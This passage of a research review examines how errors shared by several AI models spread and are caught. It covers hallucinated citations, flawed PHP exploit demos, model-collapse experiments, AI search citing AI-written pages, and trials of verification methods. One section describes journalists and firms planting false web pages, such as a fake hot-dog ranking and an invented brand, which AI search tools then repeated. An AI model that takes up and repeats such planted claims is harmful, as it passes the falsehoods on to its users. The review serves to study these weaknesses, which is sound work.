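*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares the estimate with a far lower count in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who identified 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. They found that the share of papers with at least one fabricated citation rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one hallucinated reference for every seven papers. Both studies show a steep rise, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than twenty.

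Some of that gap probably arises because one method confirms individual fakes and the other estimates an excess. A count of confirmed fakes misses any the checkers couldn't be sure of, while an estimate of the excess can include real works if, for example, authors now cite more material that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues tested their figure in several ways and regard it as a lower bound because they looked only for titles that don't exist.

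Close inspection tends to clear most suspicious references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, used deliberately strict criteria and confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as hallucinated. Even so, it found that the number of confirmed cases in one major conference's proceedings rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Hallucinated references also get through peer review at leading conferences. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, July 2026) checked the final versions of papers accepted by four such conferences on machine learning and computer security. Usually fewer than 1% of references failed the check. But in 2025 about one in twenty papers at two of the conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two likely hallucinated references, and some award-winning papers had them too. The count includes references to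 real works with badly wrong author lists.

These totals are good evidence that models' errors survive editing, but much weaker evidence that papers share the same errors, because thousands of papers could each cite a different nonexistent work. Zhao and colleagues did find a growing number of titles that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' references on Google Scholar, as we would expect if papers were repeating the same nonexistent references.

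The researchers' main estimate, however, probably leaves out the most widely cited phantom references. They counted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had consistently cited a work with the same title. "Education governance and datafication" could pass as a real article under that rule because so many people have cited it. The researchers needed a rule like this to avoid flagging obscure but genuine works, though a careful author who searches for the title can be misled in the same way.

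### Test programs with the same mistaken assumption

In October 2026, news broke of a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Programmers soon published many small programs that supposedly showed how to exploit it. Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, put the number in the thousands and reported that they didn't work against an ordinary PHP server.

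According to Taylor, most of the programs assumed that the server already had another serious security hole, which made the demonstration meaningless. Some came with a test server that had this hole, so the program appeared to succeed. Taylor argues that so many people would never have made such an odd mistake independently, and that it came from Claude and other models.

This reasoning has the same gap as the reasoning about misprints. Programmers who share code publicly often copy and adapt each other's work, so one early program could have spread the assumption without any use of a model. Taylor wrote the post ten hours after the news broke, linked to three examples, and didn't say how many programs the claim was based on. The post is a knowledgeable observer's impression. Distinguishing copying from shared use of a model would require comparing the programs' code and dates.

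Later reports partly support it. Adrian Sanabria, who was following the flaw, wrote in the second week that none of the publicly available programs seemed to work, although two security firms apparently had working versions they hadn't released. On the first day, Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) had said only that the programs' effectiveness varied. The flaw was real, and attackers had tried to use it against decoy systems. Anyone who took the large number of programs as confirmation would have overestimated how easy the flaw was to exploit, but would still have been right to install the fix.

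The mistake was also easy to expose by running just one of the programs against an unmodified server, and agreement among the others could not change the result.

### Copying without a citation

None of these cases involves several firms misreading the same regulation. The closest evidence is Gracia's finding that other websites repeat mistakes that the European Union has officially corrected, but those sites copied faulty official text, and nothing suggests that models were responsible. Zhao and colleagues expect such errors to be more common and harder to detect outside science. Readers can usually check in a database whether a scientific reference exists, but no comparable index covers factual claims in policy memos or client notes.

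Traced cases are also a poor guide to how often errors spread, because someone had to notice each error first. A chemist spotted a ridiculous phrase, an editor saw an unfamiliar article under a familiar name, and a programmer ran code that failed. A filing date that is three months off doesn't look odd. Ten traced cases would represent a thousand shared errors if people notice one in a hundred, but little more than ten if they notice nearly all of them.

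Models make errors even harder to trace. Greenberg could follow a claim from paper to paper because the papers printed their citations, even when those citations were misleading. A writer who takes a date from a model usually has nothing to cite, because the model can't reliably name the page the date came from. If the writer then checks the date on another firm's website, they may cite that firm instead.

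If Puy and colleagues mapped the twenty articles in the deadline case, they would probably find that all twenty give 30 September without a source and that none cites another. The map would look the same if twenty people had each read the rule for themselves. The evidence that the date came from three models would be in the writers' chat histories, which publishers have no reason to print.

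## Experiments on errors returning to models through training and search

Once the twenty articles with the wrong deadline are online, the error can return to language models in two ways. Developers may collect the articles as training text, and the error then reappears when a new model comes out months or years later. A model that searches the web can find the articles the same day and cite them as support for 30 September. Search can mislead even a model that learned the right date in training, because models rely heavily on the documents they retrieve.

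Most experiments on these feedback loops measure how varied a model's answers are or how well it predicts text, and few count false statements. Variety can fall while the average answer stays just as accurate.

### How rare content disappears

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on the training loop, described in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation of every passage. They then trained the next generation on those continuations instead of the articles, and repeated this for nine generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the last generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers call this decline *model collapse*. Models first lose rare content, and eventually their output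 bears little resemblance to the original text.

They measured the decline by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as unsure of each next word as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely words. Training on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, and the later generations lost 20 to 28 points of that gain. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round, the loss was minor.

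The main cause of collapse is that a finite sample misses rare things. If a fact appears in a share *q* of passages, and each of the *M* passages a model writes has the same chance of containing it, the chance that none does is (1 − *q*)ᴹ. For a fact found in one passage in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 passages will miss it 37% of the time. A later generation trained only on a sample that missed the fact cannot recover it. Mistakes in fitting the text also add new content. Later generations wrote some sentences that the original model would almost never have produced.

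Sampling alone doesn't favour false claims over true ones. In the simplest version of the theory, where each generation exactly reproduces the proportions in its sample, one version of a claim eventually displaces all the others. Shumailov and colleagues show that each version's chance of doing so equals its original share. If 60% of articles give the wrong date, 30 September, and 40% give the correct one, 30 June, the wrong date has a 60% chance of displacing the correct one. The expected share of wrong articles therefore stays at 60%, but in the end all the articles give the same date.

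A model that always gives the most common answer also changes the articles' average accuracy, and can raise it. Suppose 60% of articles are right on each of four questions, and only 40% are right on a fifth. Average accuracy is then 56%. If every new article repeats the majority's answer, average accuracy rises towards 80%, but the correct answer to the fifth question gradually disappears. As with pooled answers, comparing articles would reveal almost none of the remaining errors.

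### Keeping the original text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that earlier studies mostly discarded the old text whenever a model produced new text, while old pages on the real web largely remain. The researchers trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then had each generation of models write a new set of the same size. The models got steadily worse when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved slightly when the new stories were added to the old ones.

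They also proved a version of this for a much simpler system, in which each generation fits a straight-line relationship to data from the one before. If one round of fitting adds one unit of error, replacing the data each round gives ten units after ten rounds. When data accumulate, the *i*-th round adds at most 1/*i*² units, so the total is at most 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a compatible result in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, using a statistical model of language. In that model, collapse is unavoidable with synthetic data alone but avoidable if the synthetic share stays below a certain maximum.

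Accumulation doesn't prevent all losses. In a test with photographs of faces, models trained on data that still included the original photographs stopped generating details such as glasses. Accumulation also keeps any errors in the original text, so a developer who preserved all text from before ChatGPT would also preserve the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

### One model or sixteen

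*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) tested whether several models that learn from each other decline more slowly than one that learns only from itself. The researchers divided 0.8 million tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. Each copy trained on its own portion and wrote continuations of the passages in it. The researchers then pooled and shuffled these continuations, divided them equally among the copies, and trained the copies again. After each of ten rounds, they averaged the copies' perplexity on the same set of real articles.

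The best number of models depended on how long the process ran. A single model had the best average over the first two or three rounds. Four models had the best average over all ten, both with OPT-125M and with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model of about the same size. When the OPT-125M test ran for twenty rounds, the best number kept rising. With versions of the models nearly three times as large, sixteen did best over ten rounds, mainly because the single model declined more steeply.

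Dividing the data lowers accuracy in the first round, when all the text is real and training on more of it helps. A single model trains on all 0.8 million tokens, while each of sixteen copies trains on 50,000 and is tested on text drawn from the whole collection. The choice of test affects this result. When Hodel and West trained two models on two different collections and tested each on its own collection, the pair beat a single model from the start.

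In later rounds, a single model gets back only its own writing, so it learns little and reinforces its mistakes. With sixteen copies, each gets about fifteen-sixteenths of its text from the others, which learned from articles it has never seen. The researchers hypothesize that the same text can improve one model and harm another, depending on what each has already learned. But their checks suggest that part of the decline comes from overfitting, in which a model trains too long on a small body of text and gets worse at predicting other text.

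The benefit came from differences between the models. Two copies of a model trained on identical data declined much as a single model did, while pairing OPT-125M with GPT-2 worked better than pairing either with a copy of itself. This is discouraging for the deadline case, where the three models had learned from much the same text. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real articles in every round narrowed the gap between one model and many, but hardly changed which number of models worked best.

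Hodel and West did not measure factual errors. A model can become better at predicting the wording of an encyclopedia and still get its dates wrong. Hodel and West also averaged the models' separate scores without testing whether the models made the same mistakes, so the experiment can't show how often a reader would notice a mistake by comparing the models.

### From small models to commercial ones

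Hodel and West estimate that leading models probably have trillions of parameters, compared with 125 to 355 million in their experiment, and are trained on about a million times as much text. In the laboratory, later rounds of training use mostly or entirely text that nobody selected. Developers of commercial models add new text to old and filter it, and people have usually already chosen which of a model's answers to publish. Filtering may help a good deal. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) repeats the recursive training with a similar set-up and reports that using a detector of AI text can prevent the decline.

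Commercial models have kept improving while AI text has spread to between a tenth and a third of web pages. The small experiments are therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but a poor guide to how fast it works. The larger models in these experiments declined more steeply, which is a reason for some caution, although a comparison between 125 and 350 million parameters is weak evidence about models with trillions.

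Filters are much better suited to catching a general decline in model output than a single false claim. A quality filter would remove the jackrabbit text but keep a clear, grammatical article that wrongly gives the deadline as 30 September. A filter for AI text would also miss that article if only the date came from a model. None of these training experiments inserted a known false claim and tracked it from one generation of models to the next.

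### When people stop looking further

Rare knowledge can also disappear because people stop looking for it. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, models a community whose members can pay full price to draw from the whole range of knowledge or use a cheaper AI tool that leaves out the extremes. They choose based on what they expect to gain. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent draws, so each person who uses the AI tool narrows it slightly for the next person.

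Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the full range, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI answers cost the same as other knowledge, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they are 50% cheaper. Peterson reports the increase as 2.3 times for the 20% discount and 3.2 times for the 50% discount, though 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

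In the paper's model, AI answers omit what is unusual but are never false, although the paper describes the result as moving away from the truth. An answer about a filing rule, for example, might leave out an exemption that applies to a handful of companies. People who realise that rare knowledge is valuable may also limit the damage by paying for it, which AI models can't do.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a later economic modelling paper, adds that someone who works out an answer usually leaves a little knowledge for others to use. For example, a writer who reads the rule and publishes an independent explanation adds evidence, while one who asks a model for the date may add none. There is little evidence that this is happening across society. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reviews several findings, including research on activity at Stack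 Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, and concludes that they only partly support the mechanism.

### How often AI search cites AI text

Errors can return to models through search only if models find and use pages that models wrote, and they often do. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools. Of the cited pages the researchers could read, Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged about 16% as AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

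These figures are probably underestimates, because Pangram missed 31% of a sample of articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed the same proportion overall, the true overall share would be about 23%. Allaham and Diakopoulos warn that a page written with AI isn't necessarily wrong, and they did not check the pages' accuracy.

The four tools mostly cited different pages. Their lists contain 27,264 addresses, or 26,266 without duplicates, so fewer than 4% of the pages were on more than one list, unless small differences in the addresses hid some matches. Someone comparing two tools would see mostly different sources, which would look like independent support even if the pages took their facts from the same model.

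Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, classified 38.9% of ChatGPT's references in January 2026 and 42.7% in June as AI-generated, a much higher share than Allaham and Diakopoulos found. They work for Graphite, a marketing firm, and most of their questions ask for the best product, restaurant or performer, topics on which marketers produce pages in bulk. On their other questions, the June figure was 27.5%. They also used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted mixed texts as AI-generated. Explanations of a filing rule seem closer to the topics that Allaham and Diakopoulos chose, but neither study tested questions about regulation.

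### When a model retrieves its own answers

Druck and Smith also simulated what happens when a model's answers become its sources. They gave a model a question and real web pages, collected ten answers, and had the model expand one of them into an article. In one version, that article replaced one of the pages before the next round. In a more realistic version, the article joined a pool that the model searched. They ran 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time.

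GPT-5.2 at first gave ten different lists when asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a video site. After five rounds of the simulation, all ten lists named the same people. Some people who had appeared often at first were no longer listed, and repeating the simulation produced a different set of people.

One article was often enough to start this. The models cited articles based on their own answers 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human ones. Better writing explains only part of the difference, since among pages that scored full marks for relevance, organisation and directness, the rates were 38.2% and 13.3%. A publisher who asks a model about a rule and posts the answer therefore creates the kind of page that the model is more likely to cite later. No one has tested whether a model would also favour articles based on answers from another company's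 model.

Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer, since answers to those should agree. Their result is therefore about the variety of answers and doesn't show whether a factual error, such as a false date, would spread. They also added no new human writing during the simulations, so the simulated conditions were harsher than those on the real web.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, did measure accuracy. They started with 1,000 questions with known answers and ten web pages per question, then added as many as twenty pages written by a small OpenAI model. In one test, the model combined information from the real pages into articles meant to rank well in search. In another, it wrote articles and replaced names and numbers with false ones. The table gives results for a standard search method that matches keywords.

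| AI-written share of all pages | Share of top ten (ordinary articles) | Correct answers | Share of top ten (false articles) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 69.5% | 14.0% | 67.9% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 24.3% | 66.8% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 19.0% | 65.6% |

The ordinary AI articles came to dominate the search results without making the answers noticeably worse. One reason is that they were better sources. A model acting as judge rated 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the real pages. This resembles the example in which repeating the majority's answer raises accuracy. The study doesn't report whether the remaining wrong answers became more alike.

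The false articles did less harm than their number would suggest, because the answering model hardly ever cited them. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Some of that drop may be noise, since accuracy also varied between 66.6% and 69.0% when a language model ranked the pages instead and kept out nearly all the false articles. But these articles contained random falsehoods that the real pages contradicted. An error that most real pages share, such as an outdated deadline, would be harder for a model to reject.

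### False claims planted on the web

A few people have published a false claim on the real web to see whether AI tools would repeat it. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes spending twenty minutes on an article that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the article's claims. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them. The two companies' products made the same error because they had found the same page, not because of their training data.

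In *The AI Slop Loop*, Lily Ray describes a similar test from January 2026 that used an AI-written post about an invented update to Google's search engine. The post said that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, Google's AI summaries presented the update as real.

How long such claims last is much less clear. The Donut (2026), a newsletter, found that Google's summaries still repeated the hot-dog ranking on 23 February, five days after the date in the BBC article's web address and after several other outlets had explained the hoax. Nobody appears to have tracked a planted claim for months or checked whether it entered a later model's training data.

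These tests also favored the false claim, since no other page discussed the subject. Ahrefs, a marketing-software company, tried a harder case. It invented a brand, published an official page denying certain stories about it, and planted those stories elsewhere. According to PPC Land's *what ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about ai search*, almost all of the eight AI tools tested used the false stories despite the denial. Roger Montti argued that the experiment couldn't separate truth from lies because the brand was fictional. The tools had no particular reason to trust the brand's official page, which lacked the long record and many links from other sites that a regulator's website has.

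How often chatbots repeat false claims already in circulation varies widely between tools and over time. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in August 2024 and again a year later. The Decoder reports that in the second test Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini about 17%. Perplexity rejected every false claim in the first test but repeated almost half in the second.

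NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a more recent test with NewsGuard, found that chatbots did surprisingly well. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. This kind of check works when a claim can be traced to a source with a bad reputation. But a chatbot that judged the twenty articles about the filing rule by their publishers' reputations would have little reason to doubt the date.

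## Trials of ways to catch shared errors

Most trials test whether a check catches one model's mistakes. Whether it would also catch a mistake that several models share depends on what the checker consults. An editor can catch a wrong deadline by reading the rule that sets it, however many models repeat the error, but probably can't catch it by asking a second model.

### People who start from a model's answer

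In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 373 consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business case designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to recommend the brand with the most growth potential. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Without AI, 84% chose the right brand. With GPT-4, 71% did, and among those who had also been trained to use it, 60% did.

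The gap between the two AI groups could be chance, but a smaller experiment had a similar result. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), people wrote cover letters with an assistant that made some faulty suggestions. Those who had learned how the system worked accepted more of the faulty ones, possibly because knowing more about a tool makes people trust it more.

The consultants with AI finished 7 to 11 minutes sooner than the others, who took about 38 minutes. Graders who didn't know the right answer also rated the AI users' reasoning as more coherent, even when it led to the wrong brand. An editor who judged these recommendations by how well they read would have had less warning of the mistake. Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

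Even so, most consultants with AI were right. If twenty from the trained group had each published a recommendation, about eight would have named a wrong brand, compared with three of twenty without AI. A reader who compared the trained group's recommendations would have seen plenty of disagreement. But these consultants all had the interview notes, whereas if twenty writers all print 30 September, probably none of them read the final rule closely. The study also has only one task of this kind, and it used GPT-4 as of April 2023. On 18 product-development tasks within the model's abilities, AI raised the quality of other consultants' work by about 30%.

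The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) more closely resembles checking a date. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. No AI had produced the figures, and the researchers had planted the errors.

| Planted error | Share of people who caught it |
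|---|---|
| Spelling mistake, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| A figure from the table, but for the wrong year or type of emission | about 77% |
| A figure that breaks the reporting rules | 31% |

An outdated deadline is similar to a figure for the wrong year. If twenty writers had each checked the date against the final rule and caught the error as often as the participants did, about fifteen would have corrected it. An error that takes some understanding of the rules to spot is much more likely to go uncorrected. Participants caught 31% of these errors, even though a summary of the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. At that rate, about fourteen of twenty writers would print the error.

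Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. When people had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected, they rejected fewer correct and incorrect figures, so their accuracy hardly changed. People with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of West Point cadets followed incorrect advice, and both groups discounted correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

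Beck's participants were online workers who earned about £2 for the task, and professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of over-reliance on AI in studies where experts did something close to their real job. But expertise is far from complete protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists had no document that settled the matter, so an editor who checks a filing deadline against the rule should find it easier to reject a wrong answer.

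Fewer trials have involved people who write or edit for a living. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), professional journalists used AI to turn articles into scripts for short videos. The AI introduced four of the six major errors in their scripts. One script mentioned "training" railings, and when an editor asked about it, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The study is tiny, and many of the errors it found were empty dialogue or awkward phrases rather than false facts.

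Scientists also seem to check fluent text less closely. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that authors edited abstracts less when they considered them more readable, and that familiarity with AI made little difference. A wrong date in a well-written paragraph may therefore get less scrutiny than a correct date in a clumsy one.

The nearest evidence on lawyers comes from about 100 law students. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that when Nicholas Bednar and colleagues had them all revise a memo with AI, weak memos often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of that would happen anyway, because memos that score unusually well partly by luck tend to score lower the next time. If the decline is real, it would be a particular problem for shared errors, because the one writer in twenty who had read the rule correctly could end up with the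 wrong date after revising. The summary doesn't report whether this happened.

### A second model as checker

Warnings from other models can help people resist a model's mistakes. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians assess six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three models from different families. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

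However, the researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, so there is no reason to think the three checking models were prone to them. If ChatGPT and the checkers all shared an error, the light would presumably be green, and the physician would have one more reason to accept the error.

Gorbett and colleagues (November 2026) measured how often two models make the same mistake when judging a claim. They tested 15 openly available models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used both the models' yes-or-no answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. They call it *false agreement* when two models accept the same false claim.

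With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% of false claims to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is partly because two families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, pairing different families still reduced false agreement by less than one percentage point with the first kind of probe and not at all with the second. The false agreement rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it matters a great deal which two models a publisher pairs, but brand is a poor basis for choosing them.

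The two-source formula explains why the gain is so small. About half of false agreement would occur even if the errors were independent, because both models are often wrong. Suppose two models each accept 21% of false claims, close to the average for the first kind of probe, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both accept the same false claim 10.4% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.7%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each error rate to 16% reduces it to 7.4%. A publisher may therefore gain more from a more accurate checker than from one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

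Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate one's errors. The models tested are weaker than the commercial ones most writers use, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where a model had it. Leading models of 2026 would accept fewer false claims, but a second model would not necessarily expose a larger share of those the first accepted.

### Asking about a claim and its opposite

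Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but publishers need a checker because they don't know this. Gorbett and colleagues therefore devised a test that works without the right answers. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must have made a mistake. If two models accept both statements, they must have made the same mistake.

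Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true statement, so the test proves that they share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, both reject the true statement, so their answers are consistent and the test can't distinguish these shared errors from correct agreement.

Further analysis of the same answers cannot solve this. If someone swapped the labels "true" and "false" on one of those four pairs, the models' answers would stay the same but would now be correct. Telling the two situations apart requires outside information. When the researchers adjusted for the models' habit of saying yes too often, the test confirmed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It finds least in models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones a publisher would most want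 to use.

In the deadline case, the test would involve asking the models whether the final rule sets the deadline at 30 September and whether it doesn't. All three would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the test would not detect an error.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. On one dataset, reviewing the 10% it ranked most likely to be false caught 78% of the shared errors when the detector had trained on similar claims, but only 38% when it had trained on other datasets. A publisher can't use the detector with a commercial model, because it needs access to the model's internal activity.

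### Adding more models

Choosing among models' answers, whether by voting or by routing each question to a suitable model, can't help when every model is wrong. Chen measured how much this limits such methods, using 67 models from 21 providers.

All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The best single model solved 83.6%, so a selector that always picked a correct answer when any model gave one could have gained 11 points. The best model's score seems low for 2026, so automated grading may have marked some correct answers wrong. If so, the true rate of joint failure would also be lower.

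Real selectors fell far short of the limit. In a test with 15 models, a trained router achieved about 9% of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Chen asked GPT-5-mini to choose the best model for each question, it chose the same model every time. Kohli likewise found that better vote-counting recovers little of the loss from correlated errors.

At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model was wrong on ten of the same questions (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, one model will often pick the right answer by luck, so multiple-choice exams probably understate how often models fail together when they write explanations. But ten questions is a small number, and some may have become ambiguous without their options.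 Chen also counted joint failures even when the models gave different wrong answers, so a reader who compared the answers might still have noticed an error.

A second reader can be very useful if a disagreement sends someone back to the document. Property Insurance Coverage Law describes a case in which several AI models interpreted the wording of an insurance policy differently from a group of researchers. The researchers reread the policy, decided that they had missed something and corrected their published work. The disagreement prompted the check, but the researchers used the policy itself to decide who was right. In the deadline case, the models' answers would not have prompted a check.

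### Going back to the source

Chen's limit doesn't apply to a system that looks up the answer. In Epstein's test, all 28 models got the vaccine rule wrong from memory but right when given the current text. This is good evidence that the text of a rule can correct a shared error, but the conditions for retrieval were ideal because Epstein had already found the right passage.

Commercial tools have to find the right documents themselves, and often fail. Stanford HAI reports that specialised legal research tools, which retrieve documents before answering, gave false or unsupported answers to at least one in six queries. An earlier study found a rate of 58% to 82% for general chatbots, though on different questions. In one example, a legal tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Legal databases contain old law as well as new, so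 retrieval can return the outdated rules it is meant to keep out of answers.

A randomised trial was more encouraging. In it, 127 law students each completed six legal tasks, two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval (Michigan Law, 2025). Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Powered Lawyering* that both tools improved the students' work and that Vincent AI did so without introducing more hallucinations. The trial doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes were the same across students.

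A model can misread a document even when it has the right one. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested models on newsroom-style document research and found that they added interpretations the documents didn't support and turned attributed opinions into general statements. Many models can also misread the same thing, as when 13 of Epstein's 28 models overlooked the clause about exceptional circumstances in the prompt.

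Retrieval from the open web is a weaker safeguard than retrieval from an official text. In a study described in Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and other assistants. They found a significant problem in almost half, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Will 'AI-Assisted' Journalists Bring Errors and Retractions?*.

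If most publishers retrieved from the same legal database, it would become a new common source of errors. If the database took a week to replace the regulator's proposal with the final rule, every article written with it that week could again give 30 September, this time citing an official document. Gracia's corrected European laws pose a similar risk, because the faulty originals are still online and a tool may retrieve them. But a database company is more like a wire agency than a model's developer is, because it can correct the text in one place and, if it records who looked up the rule, warn them.

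Tools that share a database don't necessarily make the same mistakes. Afane and colleagues tested two commercial tools on unemployment insurance. Both retrieved statutes, but they tended to make opposite mistakes.

### Checking that references exist

Software can look up every reference in a draft and flag those that match no known work. This works just as well when several models invent the same title, because the software checks a catalogue rather than relying on a model. Zhao and colleagues' software handled about 95% of references automatically, so routine checking takes little human effort.

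Checking references against a catalogue stops working once an invented title gets into the catalogue, as "Education governance and datafication" did on Google Scholar. The more authors cite a phantom reference, the more likely it is to pass the check. Using a catalogue that lists only works that publishers have registered would avoid this problem, but the check would wrongly flag more real but obscure works.

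False alarms take up editors' time. In the study of computing-education research, someone had to examine about fifteen suspicious references for each one that strict checks confirmed as hallucinated. No controlled trial appears to have tested whether giving editors reference-checking software reduces the number of phantom references in print.

Lawyers already have good case databases, but many evidently don't use them. The News reports that a public database tracks more than 1,100 court filings in which judges flagged AI-generated errors. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI on the responsible use of AI, had to apologise to a bankruptcy judge for fabricated citations and misquoted statutes.

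A reference can also be real but fail to support the claim. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of filings in which all the cases exist but no lawyer seems to have engaged with them. Similarly, a reference checker would approve an article that links to the correct rule but gives the wrong deadline.

### Measures that publishers could take together

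Publishers could disclose which models they use, but researchers have tested disclosure mainly for its effect on readers. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) used eye-tracking to measure how people read news articles with notices about AI. It didn't test whether the notices helped anyone find mistakes. One of its sample notices explains that an AI tool helped with structure, language and fact-checking, and that a journalist reviewed the article. The notice includes where to report errors but doesn't name the tool.

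The useful part of an AI disclosure notice for catching shared errors would be the model's name. If all twenty articles named their models, the compliance officer would see that they came from three models at most. That would be a reason to give their agreement less weight, although three models from three companies might still look like independent sources. A notice stating which version of the rule the writer had consulted would be more helpful. Nobody appears to have tested either kind of notice.

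Naming an expert reviewer is also mostly untested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that over-reliance on automated systems seems to vary with accountability and other factors, so reviewers might check more carefully if their names appeared on the article. But they would still have to compare the article with the rule. An expert who had followed the proposed rule closely a year earlier might remember 30 September and see nothing odd about it.

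Corrections currently happen one publisher at a time, often because an outsider notices a problem. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* reports that the technology site CNET corrected several AI-generated articles on personal finance in 2023 after readers found errors. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a Dutch freelancer spotted suspicious quotations in another journalist's article and contacted the people quoted. There is no sign in either case that anyone warned other publishers.

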